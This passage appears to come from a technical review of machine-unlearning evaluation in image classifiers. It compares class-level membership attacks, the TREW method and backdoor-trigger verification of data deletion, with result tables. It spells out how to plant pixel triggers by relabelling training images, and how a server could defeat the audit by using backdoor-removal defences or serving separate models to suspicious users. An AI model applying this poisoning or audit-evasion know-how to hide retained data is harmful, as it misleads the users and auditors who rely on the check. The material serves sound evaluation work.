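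| Method | Ordinary attack, MIA efficacy (%) | U-LiRA accuracy (%) | CMIA, average over classes (%) | CMIA, automobile to truck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100 | 50 (ideal) | 95.27 | 90.10 |
| Fine-tuning | 96.53 | 72.57 | 84.78 | 76.65 |
| Random relabelling | 94.99 | 96.79 | 49.21 | 35.18 |
| Gradient ascent | 96.70 | 84.47 | 28.15 | 17.14 |
| Boundary shifting | 85.91 | 81.08 | 25.73 | 21.53 |
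| ℓ1-sparse | 100 | 98.32 | 14.19 | 10.95 |
| SalUn | 96.33 | 97.50 | 9.62 | 6.51 |
| SCRUB | 85.01 | 71.91 | 10.24 | 9.74 |
| Projection | 97.20 | 79.30 | 67.19 | 52.23 |
| SCAR | 95.87 | 92.38 | 71.93 | 56.08 |
| TREW | 97.65 | 71.12 | 95.82 | 83.63 |

ℓ1-sparse gives the clearest warning about the ordinary attack. Its score of 100 is identical to the retrained model's, but U-LiRA can tell its models from retrained ones 98.32% of the time. SalUn is less than four points from the target on the ordinary attack and more than 80 points from it on CMIA.

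CMIA and U-LiRA also sometimes give conflicting results. SCRUB is about as hard to detect with U-LiRA as TREW is, but its CMIA score is 85 points below the average for retrained models. SCAR has the third-best CMIA score in the table, yet U-LiRA detects it 92.38% of the time.

The attacks can disagree because they may use different outputs. An attacker who checked the truck logits could presumably tell SCRUB's models from retrained ones almost every time, since the truck classifier accepts about 10% of the cars on one and 90% on the other. U-LiRA's accuracy is much lower, at 71.91%, which suggests that this version of it did not use that difference. That figure is therefore a poor estimate of how detectable SCRUB is.

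This U-LiRA test was also much smaller than the one by Hayes and colleagues, who used 256 shadow models for each image. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used three unlearned shadow models and three retrained ones, and their attacker worked from statistics for the whole class. The difference between 72% and 98% is probably real, but the scores of SCRUB, TREW and fine-tuning are within 1.5 points of each other, too close to rank. The paper's headline figure, a 19% reduction in the U-LiRA gap (the distance from 50%), comes from TREW-2R, a variant that updates only two randomly chosen layers and scored 67.72%. TREW itself reduced the gap only from SCRUB's 21.91 points to 21.12.

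The automobile column covers only one pair of classes, automobile and truck, which are fairly similar. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) grouped the CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs and ranked this one second in similarity, behind cat and dog. Still, the pair is not unusually favourable to CMIA, since the retrained models' average over all ten classes is five points higher than their automobile score. The thesis also gives earlier figures for the same pair, and no method's score differs by more than 4.2 points between the two sets.

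Averaging over classes can hide failures. The retrained models average 95.27%, with a standard deviation of nearly 11 points. Scores can't exceed 100%, so at least one class probably scored far lower than the rest. TREW's average is half a point above the retrained models' average, but its score for automobiles is 6.5 points below theirs. The standard deviations for automobiles are only 1.0 points for the retrained models and 1.5 for TREW, so CMIA can distinguish TREW from retraining on that class.

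The other two datasets show a similar pattern on one pair each. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the retrained models classified 74.6% of the deleted 8s as 3s, compared with 58.7% after fine-tuning and 71.3% after TREW. In CIFAR-100, where beavers were deleted and shrews were the similar class, the figures were 74.9%, 56.8% and 71.4%. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so TREW's shortfall from retraining there is three or four images.

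Of the older methods, fine-tuning comes closest to retraining on all three pairs. One likely reason is that it never trains on the deleted images, so nothing pushes the network to give them a particular answer, and its predictions for them drift towards the classes they resemble. In these experiments, however, accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 classes fell to 85.60%, against 94.83% for retraining.

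The low score for boundary shifting is more surprising, since Boundary Shrink pushes each forgotten image toward the nearest wrong class. But that class can vary from one car to the next, and a car that ends up near the border between classes would get a weaker truck logit than a real truck.

### TREW as a test of the diagnosis

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues think most methods fail CMIA because they control the output for the deleted class but neglect how the remaining probability spreads over the other classes. If they are right, correcting that spread should improve the score. Tilted REWeighting (TREW) corrects it by giving the network a target distribution for every deleted image.

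It starts from the original model's probabilities $p(y\mid x)$, sets the forgotten class $f$ to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one:

$$\tilde p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{1-p(f\mid x)}\qquad (y\neq f).$$

It then tilts the result towards classes similar to the forgotten one:

$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\tilde p(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta s_y}}{\sum_{k\neq f}\tilde p(k\mid x)\,e^{\beta s_k}}.$$

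The similarity $s_y$ compares the last-layer weights of class $y$ with those of the forgotten class, and $\beta$ sets how strong the tilt is. The network then trains to match $q^*$ on the deleted images while continuing ordinary training on the retain set.

Suppose the original model gives a picture of a car a 99% probability of being an automobile, 0.6% of being a truck and 0.4% of being something else. Rescaling the nine remaining classes to total 100% raises the truck's share from 0.6% to 60%. The tilt is mild at the paper's default settings, giving trucks a weight of about 0.15, compared with 0.11 if all nine weights were equal. If the other eight classes share the remaining weight equally, the target for "truck" rises from 60% to about 68%.

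There is a mathematical argument for tilting. Of all the distributions over the remaining classes with a given average similarity to the forgotten class, $q^*$ is the closest to the original model's output, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let $F(\beta)$ be the divergence between the retrained model's output and $q^*$. Its slope is

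$$F'(\beta)=\sum_{y\neq f}q^*(y\mid x)\,s_y-\sum_{y\neq f}p^t(y\mid x)\,s_y,$$

where $p^t$ is the retrained model's output. The slope is negative as long as the retrained model favours similar classes more than the target does. Increasing $\beta$ therefore brings the target closer to retraining until the two averages match, and moves it away after that.

The researchers varied $\beta$ while deleting automobiles, and compared the results with a retrained model.

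| Model | CMIA, automobile to truck (%) | Accuracy on retained classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta=0$ (rescaling only) | 47.2 | 94.35 |
| $\beta=5$ | 76.1 | 94.37 |
| $\beta=10$ (default) | 82.1 | 94.28 |
| $\beta=15$ | 87.8 | 93.78 |
| $\beta=20$ | 98.6 | 77.67 |
| Retrained | 90.1 | 94.58 |

Changing the parameter that controls how strongly the target favours similar classes from 0 to 10 raises the CMIA score by 35 points and hardly affects retained accuracy. This supports the diagnosis, since the runs differ only in that parameter. Rescaling alone is not enough, probably because the original model had learned to distinguish cars from trucks, which the retrained model never had to do.

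A model can match a retrained model's CMIA score and still differ from it in other ways. TREW's average score is almost exactly the retrained one, yet even a small U-LiRA test could detect its models 71% of the time. CMIA checks only one of the nine remaining outputs, so a model could give cars the right probability of being trucks but the wrong probability of being ships. An evaluator who has already trained the classifiers for all nine classes could report all nine shares with almost no extra work.

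### What a low score proves

A low CMIA score shows that the unlearned model responds to the deleted class differently from a model that never trained on it. In their summary for general readers, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues describe this as a sign of "subtle traces of the deleted class". That is correct if a trace means any evidence of the model's history, but the score doesn't show that the model retains information about what cars look like.

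If an engineer deleted the automobile output from the original model and changed nothing else, the CMIA score would probably be low, because the network had learned to give cars a low truck logit. But the network would still contain everything it had learned about cars. The score would also be low if the engineer instead trained the network on random wrong labels until it gave every car an 11% probability of belonging to each remaining class. In that case the cause would be over-unlearning, because the model's predictions would no longer reflect the resemblance between cars and trucks, as a retrained model's would.

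The paper gives no CMIA score for the original model, which makes these cases harder to separate. If the original scored 5%, an unlearned model at 7% might have barely changed. If the original scored 40%, a score of 7% would mean that unlearning had moved the model away from the target.

Another group's results suggest that both kinds of model exist. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) measured how much of a deleted class comes back when an auditor trains only the last layer on artificial data. They also used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and averaged over the ten classes. After relearning, retrained models recognised 32.7% of the deleted class's test images. SCRUB and SalUn have almost the same CMIA score, but SCRUB's models recognised 33.2%, about as much as the retrained ones, while SalUn's recognised 80.9%. Each group trained its own models with its own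 settings, so the comparison is indirect. Even so, an evaluator could not have told from the low CMIA scores of SCRUB and SalUn which had left more of the class to recover.

A better CMIA score would not have shown whether the class was forgotten either. DELETE, the method of Zhou and colleagues, sets the forgotten class's probability to zero and keeps the relative sizes of the others. TREW has the same target when $\beta=0$, and at that setting it scored 47.2% on CMIA, far above SCRUB and SalUn. Yet Dehghani and colleagues found that DELETE's models recognised 95.2% of the deleted class after relearning. They did not test TREW, so it is unclear whether the tilt changes this. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports that, for many methods, hidden features still separate a class that the model no longer predicts.

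### Tuning a method to pass

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues call CMIA a heuristic and recommend it as a complement to other tests. No theorem links the size of the gap to how much a model has leaked. The test also becomes less informative once developers optimise for it, which they could easily do. The table shows that changing $\beta$, a single number in the training target, can move the score from 47% to almost 99%.

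The last step, from 15 to 20, raises the score above the retrained model's 90.1% and lowers retained accuracy by 16 points. The score at 20 is 8.5 points above the retrained model's, slightly further from it than the default setting's 82.1%, which is 8.0 points below. The paper describes the result at 20 as stronger robustness to the attack, but an evaluator should count distance in both directions. The paper's summary column averages signed differences over four measures, so an excess on CMIA can cancel a shortfall on another measure.

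A high score without a retrained reference is just as hard to interpret. When the researchers used TREW to delete CIFAR-100 classes one after another, the average score was 96.3% for one class, 92.3% for five and 87.1% for ten. They attribute the fall to accumulated error. But they give no retrained score for those classes, so 96.3% could be a close match or a large overshoot. For beavers, the retrained score was only about 75%.

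TREW also has an advantage on CMIA because its designers built the method and the test around the same observation. TREW trains the network to lean towards similar classes, and CMIA measures that lean. Some of the evidence is less circular. The researchers kept $\beta$ at 10 for every dataset, and TREW came within four points of retraining on the digits and the beavers as well. On U-LiRA, which they did not design, TREW had only a slight lead. A developer tuning against CMIA could choose the settings on some classes and report the score on others.

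Damage to the neighbouring class can also distort the score. Because CMIA fits a new cut-off to each model, an unlearning method that weakens the network's response to real trucks also lowers the cut-off that cars have to exceed. The score then rises even though the model is worse. This may partly explain the result at $\beta=20$, where the retained accuracy collapsed.

Milder damage of this kind can be hard to notice in an average. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny reports that deleting willow trees from CIFAR-100 with TREW reduced accuracy on maple trees from 73% to 47%, while no other class lost more than seven points. Yet most of the willows were relabeled as palm tree (25%), forest (17%) or oak tree (14%), not maple tree. In *Deep Unlearning*, dogs were the only class to lose accuracy after projection removed cats. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* calls this kind of harm to retained data "over-unlearning".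 Evaluators who report CMIA should therefore also give the accuracy of each similar class before and after the deletion, including classes that received few of the deleted images.

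## Planting a backdoor and checking whether it disappears

Membership attacks and CMIA look for traces left by ordinary training, which can be faint. An evaluator who controls some of the training data can plant a much stronger signal, such as a link between four white pixels in particular positions and the label "bird", which a network wouldn't learn from ordinary photographs. If the network could have learned that link only from images in the forget set and still follows it after deletion, it has kept something it learned from those images.

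*Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022), which first appeared as *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020), compared membership attacks with backdoors. In its scenario, a user asks a company to delete their data, then sends 30 queries to the company's model to check whether the company complied. When the risk of falsely accusing an honest company was set at 0.1%, a membership attack on CIFAR-10 failed to detect retained data 95% of the time. Allowing a 10% risk lowered this miss rate to 16%, but on a large set of handwritten digits it was still 85%. For a backdoor, the calculated miss rate was practically zero even at the 0.1% risk.

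### The procedure

To test the deletion of automobiles from CIFAR-10, an evaluator would take these steps:

1. Choose a private trigger, such as four pixels at random positions, and a target label, such as "bird".
2. Stamp the trigger on some of the automobile training images, change their labels to "bird" and keep a list of them.
3. Train the original model on all the data, altered images included.
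4. Stamp the trigger on test images and measure the backdoor ASR. If it is low, the backdoor did not take and the test cannot work.
5. Run the unlearning method on all 5,000 automobile training images, including the altered ones.
6. Measure the backdoor ASR again, and compare it with that of a model retrained without any of those 5,000 images.

The target label should belong to a retained class. If the target were "automobile", deleting that output unit would bring the ASR to zero without changing the rest of the network. The deletion request also has to list the altered images individually. They are now labelled "bird", so a search for images labelled "automobile" would leave them in the retain set.

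In step 4 the evaluator should leave out photographs of birds, which any good model labels "bird" with or without the trigger. Including them in a test set with ten equal classes raises the lowest achievable ASR from near zero to about 10%.

A company can use the same procedure to test its own deletion software for faults. Sommer and colleagues suggest setting the backdoor's target to a label that the finished product never uses, so that the backdoor cannot cause wrong answers for customers.

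### How many queries settle the question

An outside user can't retrain the model and may get only a few queries, so Sommer and colleagues treat the check as a hypothesis test. Let $p$ be the backdoor ASR if the server kept the user's data, and $q$ the backdoor ASR if it deleted the data. The user can estimate $p$ by querying the model before requesting deletion, and $q$ by querying it with a new trigger that it has probably never seen.

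Suppose the user sends $n$ different images with the trigger and accuses the server if at least $T$ of them come back with the target label. If the answers are independent, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and the two error rates are

$$\alpha=\sum_{k=T}^{n}\binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k},\qquad \beta=\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false accusation rate and $\beta$ is the miss rate, the chance that a server that kept the data goes undetected. The paper's main theorem links the two. The user chooses the highest acceptable $\alpha$, finds the lowest $T$ that stays within it, and calculates the resulting $\beta$. The inequality printed in the theorem gives a $T$ one lower than the formula above, but the paper's own results match the formula above, so implementations should use that.

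The paper uses the term "deletion confidence" for $1-\beta$, the probability of catching a server that kept the data. The term is easy to misread as the probability that a particular server deleted the data.

Take $p=0.6$ and $q=0.1$, a fairly weak backdoor.

| Queries | Accuse the server at | False accusation rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 or more successes | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 5 or more successes | 0.16% | 17% |
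| 30 | 10 or more successes | 0.05% | 0.09% |

With ten queries, a higher threshold means fewer honest servers are wrongly accused but more dishonest ones go undetected. Using thirty queries reduces both errors because the share of successes is usually closer to 60% or to 10%, so the two cases overlap less.

These figures depend on the user's own $p$. If the user's trigger works only 30% of the time, the last test in the table fails to detect a dishonest server 59% of the time.

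### Results on six datasets

Sommer and colleagues divided each dataset among many simulated users. In the main experiment, 5% of the users took part in the check, and each chose a random trigger and target label and altered half of their own examples. The trigger was four pixels on small images and four larger spots on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In news texts, the trigger replaced four of the last 15 words.

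The researchers simulated deletion by leaving a fifth of the users out of training, not by running an unlearning method, so $q$ describes perfect deletion. For ImageNet, where training required a lot of computation, they measured $q$ with new triggers instead.

The table gives the results for 30 queries. EMNIST and FEMNIST contain handwritten digits. AG News contains texts sorted into four topics, and 20News contains texts sorted into twenty. The calculated miss rates use the average $p$ and $q$ over all users and a false accusation rate of at most 0.1%.

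| Dataset | $p$ (%) | $q$ (%) | Calculated miss rate | Miss rate for one user alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 95.60 | 10.98 | 3 × 10⁻²² | 2.1 |
| FEMNIST | 99.98 | 8.48 | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁷ | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.67 | 7.75 | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3.8 |
| ImageNet | 93.87 | 0.08 | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.04 |
| AG News | 95.64 | 26.49 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 8.1 |
| 20News | 75.43 | 4.54 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.0 |

Calculated from the averages, both error rates are at or below 0.1% on every dataset. The backdoors also did little harm to ordinary predictions. The largest loss of test accuracy was 0.6 points, on ImageNet.

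The last column is the more realistic guide for a single user. It comes from the same experiments, but $p$ and $q$ can vary between users. Some users had a trigger that resembled someone else's and shared its target label. Their triggers worked even on a model that had never trained on their data, so these users couldn't tell whether their data had been deleted. Accounting for this variation raises the miss rate on CIFAR-10 from practically zero to 3.8%.

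Pooling results between users solves most of this problem. When two users averaged their rates, the miss rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.1%, and with three it was below 0.001%. AG News still had the highest miss rate, at 0.04% with three users. An evaluator who plants all the triggers can get the same protection by using several triggers with different targets.

The check needs a few dozen altered images, which can be a tiny fraction of the training data. In a test on EMNIST's 280,000 digits with only one participating user, 50 altered images gave a backdoor ASR of 48.3% and a miss rate of 3%. With 100 altered images, the ASR was 77.5% and the miss rate was about 4 in 100 million.

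### A server that tries to remove the trigger

A server that wants to keep the data could look for backdoors and remove them. Sommer and colleagues tested three defences on CIFAR-10:

- Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change to an image that produces each label, treats it as a likely trigger, and fine-tunes the model on images that carry this pattern with their correct labels.
- Neural Attention Distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model on a small set of clean images, then trains the original to imitate the copy's hidden layers.
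- SPECTRE looks for training images with unusual hidden features, discards them and retrains on the rest.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean test images (%) | $p$ (%) | $q$ (%) | Calculated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.54 | 95.67 | 7.75 | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Neural Cleanse | 90.92 | 75.90 | 10.99 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 88.72 | 74.94 | 9.60 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SPECTRE | 90.15 | 59.41 | 7.32 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

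The calculated miss rate stayed below 0.1% with 30 queries even against SPECTRE, where $p$ and $q$ are close to their values in the worked example. The defences also became less effective as more users took part.

SPECTRE usually found 40% to 60% of the altered images, and a better detector would defeat the test. The researchers simulated one by discarding altered images at random before training. With half of them gone, $p$ was still 80.6%. With 70% gone, it dropped to 25.2%, and 80% of the time the test failed to detect that the server had trained on the rest. With 90% gone, $p$ was 10.1% against a $q$ of 9.8%, so no practical number of queries would have revealed that the server had trained on the remaining tenth.

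A user can notice such a defence by measuring the backdoor ASR before the deletion request. If the rate is already low, the test has no power, and the user can try a less conspicuous trigger. Without this first measurement, the user could mistake a low rate after the request for proof of deletion.

Ordinary model updates are a milder threat to this test. The CIFAR-10 networks' backdoor ASR fell only slightly after four more passes of training on 3,840 new clean images. Differential privacy had a larger effect. On EMNIST, 30 cooperating users had a backdoor ASR of 51.7% and a miss rate of 1%.

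The calculations also assume that the server can't identify the user behind a query. If it can, it might answer each suspicious user from a separate model trained without that user's data, so Sommer and colleagues recommend anonymous connections. Even with anonymous connections, the test covers only the model that the user can query, and the server may still hold a copy of the data.

### One client's data in federated learning

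Planted triggers are especially common in research on federated learning, where a server sends a shared model to many clients, such as hospitals or phones. Each client trains the model on its own data, which never leave the client, and returns the updated weights. The server averages these weights, which mixes each client's influence with the others'. *Subspace based Federated Unlearning* (2023) argues that comparing models does not easily show whether one client's contribution has been removed. Its experiments therefore put triggers in that client's images only to measure removal, without assuming that anyone is malicious.

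Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning*, were among the first to use this test. They erased a client with a form of gradient ascent and then ran one more round of ordinary federated training. On all their datasets, backdoor ASR fell to about the same level as with retraining.

The extra round complicates the result, because ordinary training on clean data can weaken a backdoor without any unlearning. It can also hide differences between unlearning methods. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (Balordi, Stella and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that resets the weights carrying the most information about the deleted data. When one client held a class that no other client had, this clearly beat resetting the same number of random weights, but most of the advantage was gone after a single pass of retraining. An evaluator should therefore give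 the original model the same extra training without unlearning and report its backdoor ASR as a control.

Later papers use much the same design. *f-FUM* (2026) adds a three-by-three pixel pattern to a fixed share of one client's images and labels all the marked images as class 0. Every repetition starts from the same trained model, so the reported spread doesn't include variation between original models. Lanyon and colleagues found that this variation can be large for forget accuracy.

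Backdoor ASR can reveal an unlearning failure that ordinary accuracy would miss. In *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026), a fast approximate method lowered ASR from 84.35% to 71.37% in about four seconds, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The reference method took 31 minutes and lowered ASR to 9.64%, so the fast method achieved only about a sixth of that reduction. The yes-or-no test of Sommer and colleagues doesn't suit such a model, since 71% matches neither "kept" nor "deleted". The evaluator should report the ASR alongside those of the original and retrained models.

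### Accuracy on the triggered images' true labels

A falling backdoor ASR can mean that the network now ignores the trigger, or that the trigger still disrupts its predictions but no longer produces the target label. Accuracy on clean images can't distinguish these cases because clean images contain no trigger, so the evaluator also needs to measure how often the model assigns triggered images their true labels.

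Balordi and colleagues measured this on MNIST. One client stamped a white square on its digits and labelled them all "9". The table shows averages over 20 runs. The second measure leaves out images of real nines.

| Model | Backdoor ASR (%) | Triggered images given their true label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.99 | 0.01 |
| After resetting weights | 10.14 | 57.41 |
| Retrained | 0.11 | 99.14 |

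The paper sets "near-random guessing", or 10% for ten digits, as the goal for backdoor ASR, and the method meets it. But the retrained network read almost every digit correctly despite the square, so the right target was 0.11%. After the reset, the trigger no longer controlled the answer, but the network had not returned to normal, since about a third of the triggered digits got a label that was neither the true one nor "9". Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 10 percentage points for backdoor ASR and 21 for true-label accuracy.

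After a class deletion, the evaluator should measure true-label accuracy only on retained classes, because even a retrained model can't name the deleted one.

*Class-wise Federated Unlearning* (2023) comes closest to the automobile procedure. It planted triggers in the data of the class to be deleted and gave the altered images a random other label. Before unlearning, backdoor ASR was 80.91% on MNIST, 73.56% on CIFAR-10 and 73.86% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. Most methods reduced it to about 1% on average, but CDP, which prunes the parts of a network that best distinguish the target class, left it at 61.2%. None of the approximate methods got the rate as low as retraining did.

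### Where the other tests barely move

Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024), in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, compared several tests on models that had been fully retrained without the deleted data, so the models had certainly lost it. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographed house numbers).

When Xu and colleagues deleted individual training images, membership ASR and accuracy on those images hardly changed. Backdoor ASR on the deleted images fell to nearly zero, while triggers in retained images kept working. They conclude that membership attacks can't reliably verify such a deletion.

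A rate near zero after unlearning, their stated ideal for the membership test, is the wrong target for a sample of images, because Fan and colleagues' attack labelled most such images as members even after retraining. The practical conclusion still holds, because if the rate is about as high after honest retraining as before, a user can't tell a server that retrained from one that did nothing. The backdoor lets the user tell them apart because the model doesn't learn the trigger from the other images.

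The comparison does not show this advantage for the backdoor test in whole-class deletion. When Xu and colleagues deleted one class from MNIST and one from Fashion-MNIST, membership ASR and accuracy both changed clearly, but they did not report backdoor results for these deletions.

In a class-deletion test, backdoor ASR can still expose a trick that scores well on forget accuracy. If an engineer merely removes the "automobile" output unit, the model will still classify images with the trigger as birds. But backdoor ASR supports a narrower claim than it may seem to, because a trigger usually has little to do with the content of the deleted data, as *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) points out. For approximate methods, *SMS* (2025) likewise limits the conclusion to the altered images.

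### How easily the signal is lost

Xu and colleagues also changed the models after training to see whether the backdoor test would still work. It failed in all three cases:

- Randomly removing 20% of the weights in each layer brought the backdoor ASR close to zero, although no one had deleted any data.
- Fine-tuning on the original training images, without triggers and with correct labels, also lowered it.
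- After a genuine deletion, they fine-tuned the model on clean versions of the deleted images. The model had trained on those images again, but the backdoor test could not register it because the new copies had no trigger.

The second result seems to conflict with the small effect of extra training in *Athena*, but the treatments differed. Sommer and colleagues used a modest number of new images and a low learning rate, while Xu and colleagues repeated training on the original images with the initial settings. An evaluator should measure backdoor ASR before and after unlearning, with no other change to the model in between.

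They also found that the test needed triggers in about 10% of the training data, and that 5% was too little. That percentage is far higher than in *Athena*, but the training set held only 500 images, so 10% is 50 images, the same number that gave a usable signal among *Athena*'s 280,000 digits. Using that many images for the test does much more harm in a small dataset. When only 60% of the images remained for the ordinary task, accuracy fell to 44%.

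Because each planted set can verify only one deletion, Xu and colleagues propose a method that needs no altered data. It reconstructs training images from the model's weights before and after unlearning, then looks for the deleted images among them. The method still worked after pruning and fine-tuning. When they deleted a class from MNIST by random relabelling, the method recovered more images resembling the training data than it had before the deletion. It requires access to the weights, which an ordinary user of an online service doesn't have.

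Other designs also plant data but change what the evaluator looks for. The survey by Xue and colleagues describes IndirectVerify, which pairs a trigger image with a "reaction" image. Deleting the trigger image should change the model's prediction for the reaction image. DuplexGuard reverses the usual signal with a backdoor that stays inactive while the forget set is in the training data and starts working once the model has unlearned that set. This could make the result easier to interpret, because pruning or fine-tuning can disable an ordinary backdoor but is much less likely to activate a dormant one.

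## When a backdoor result misstates forgetting

Backdoor ASR measures only the link a network has learned between a trigger and its target label. Suppose an evaluator stamps a small patch on 500 of the 5,000 automobile training images, relabels those 500 as birds, and later asks for all 5,000 to be deleted. The ASR depends on what the network learned from the 500 stamped images, but nearly everything it learned about the label "automobile" came from the other 4,500, which had no patch.

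Now suppose a fault in the deletion software removes the 500 stamped images but leaves the other 4,500 in the training data. A network retrained on the remaining data never encounters the patch, so its backdoor ASR falls to the ordinary error rate, as it would after a full deletion. The network still recognises cars, however, so the fault would show up in forget accuracy but not in backdoor ASR.

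### When the target label is the deleted class

The test becomes useless if the evaluator picks the deleted class as the trigger's target label, because switching off that class's output unit alone brings the ASR to zero. The hidden layers still respond to the patch as strongly as before, and each image with the patch gets the label that previously ranked second.

The engineer has to fix the unit's score at a very large negative number to switch it off. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that setting the unit's weights and bias to zero is not enough, because the model would still predict the deleted class whenever all the other scores were negative. They used minus one billion in their runs.

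A network retrained without automobiles also has an ASR of zero in this design, because it never learned to output "automobile" for any image. Its ASR is therefore the same as that of a network that lost a single output unit, and any other method that suppresses the automobile output will score close to zero too. The ASR then repeats the forget accuracy and adds no information about the trigger.

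### Why a trigger can be easier to remove than ordinary data

A target label from a retained class avoids that problem, but the trigger may still be unusually easy to forget. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* tested this with ten federated clients training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained two original models, one where the client that would later leave held ordinary images and one where it held backdoored images. They then fine-tuned both models on the remaining clients' data, without any other unlearning step.

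The paper plots the results as curves and gives no exact figures. During fine-tuning, the model quickly forgot the backdoored data, but its accuracy on the ordinary deletion data fell only slightly.

This happens because the remaining clients' data support what the model learned from ordinary images but contradict the trigger. If the departing client's photographs of dogs resemble the other clients', continued training on the others' data preserves the shared features. The departing client's stamped dogs were labelled "bird", but the remaining clients' dogs are all labelled "dog", so each pass of fine-tuning works against the link between the stamp and "bird".

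The curves exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because successful forgetting should lower accuracy by different amounts on the two kinds of data. Three models retrained without the client's ordinary images still classified 79% to 80% of them correctly, compared with 99% for the original, so accuracy on those images had only about 20 points to fall. A model retrained without the backdoored images would rarely reproduce their false labels, so accuracy on those had much further to fall.

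A separate experiment in the same paper, run without triggers, shows that fine-tuning did leave the influence of ordinary data in the model. The researchers varied how much the clients' CIFAR-10 data overlapped, from every client having a similar mix of classes to each client holding a single class.

| Overlap between clients | Deletion data classified correctly after fine-tuning (%) | The same after retraining (%) | Test accuracy after fine-tuning (%) |
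|---|---|---|---|
| High | 99.60 | 77.76 | 78.69 |
| Moderate | 97.73 | 74.19 | 76.73 |
| Low | 56.41 | 41.30 | 54.54 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 16.26 |

With high overlap, the fine-tuned model classified nearly all the deleted images correctly, 22 percentage points more than the retrained models did. The difference was largest for images whose correct classification depended most on their having been in the training data. Among the 5% with the highest memorisation scores, the fine-tuned model got 100% right and the retrained models got 7%. A method that does this badly on ordinary images could still pass a backdoor test if the trigger loses its effect as fast as it did in the curves.

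It is less clear how far this applies to deleting a whole class. In the bottom row, removing a client means removing a class, and fine-tuning brings accuracy on that class to zero, as retraining does. But the network in that row has only 16% test accuracy, so the zero means little. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned network is better evidence, because it labelled only 0.22% of the deleted training images correctly and kept its accuracy on the other nine classes.

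When a network unlearns a whole class, it can lose the label as easily as it loses a backdoor trigger, but it can keep features that the class shares with retained classes. If the class is cars, retained photographs of trucks preserve the network's response to wheels and windscreens, while none preserve its response to a four-pixel trigger. The loss of the trigger is therefore poor evidence that the network has forgotten the features cars share with trucks.

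### A trigger that disappears from the output only

A low ASR may not even show that the network has lost the trigger. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 that labelled about 92.7% of clean test images correctly. They altered 450 of its 45,000 training images, or 1%, and gave them all the same false label. They did this separately with three well-known kinds of trigger:

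- BadNets puts a white square, three pixels wide, near the bottom right corner.
- Blended mixes the photograph with a fixed picture of random noise, in a ratio of four to one.
- WaNet bends the whole photograph slightly, always in the same way.

They then simulated a defender who has found only 45 of the 450 altered images. The main method they tested is a form of projection that removes the directions separating the known altered images from clean ones at a single layer, without further training. The defender uses validation images to choose between the last hidden layer and a middle layer. The middle layer worked better for BadNets and WaNet, and the last hidden layer worked better for Blended.

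The table shows the backdoor ASR on test images, averaged over five seeds. The bottom row is the reference for a network trained without the trigger.

| Model | BadNets (%) | Blended (%) | WaNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6 | 99.9 | 77.1 |
| Fine-tuned without the 45 known images | 94.5 | 99.9 | 77.4 |
| SalUn, simplified version | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Projection at the chosen layer | 1.5 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
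| Retrained without all 450 images | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Judging by this table, both SalUn and projection removed most of the backdoor, though the defender knew a tenth of the altered images. Projection lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and SalUn lowered it by about one point.

The researchers gave each network a little more training to see whether the trigger was gone. Each step was a single update on 120 clean images and eight of the 45 known altered ones. A network that still holds the trigger only has to reconnect it, so its backdoor ASR should rise faster than that of a network that never learned the trigger. The figures below are backdoor ASRs on validation images, again averaged over five seeds.

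| Trigger | Model | Before (%) | After 1 step (%) | After 5 steps (%) | After 10 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Projection, last layer | 40 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| | Projection, middle layer | 1 | 3 | 98 | 99 |
| | SalUn | 0 | 1 | 87 | 91 |
| | Never saw the trigger | 1 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Blended | Projection, last layer | 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Projection, middle layer | 15 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
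| | SalUn | 0 | 0 | 50 | 88 |
| | Never saw the trigger | 0 | 1 | 88 | 98 |
| WaNet | Projection, last layer | 15 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| | Projection, middle layer | 6 | 10 | 66 | 91 |
| | SalUn | 2 | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| | Never saw the trigger | 1 | 2 | 8 | 49 |

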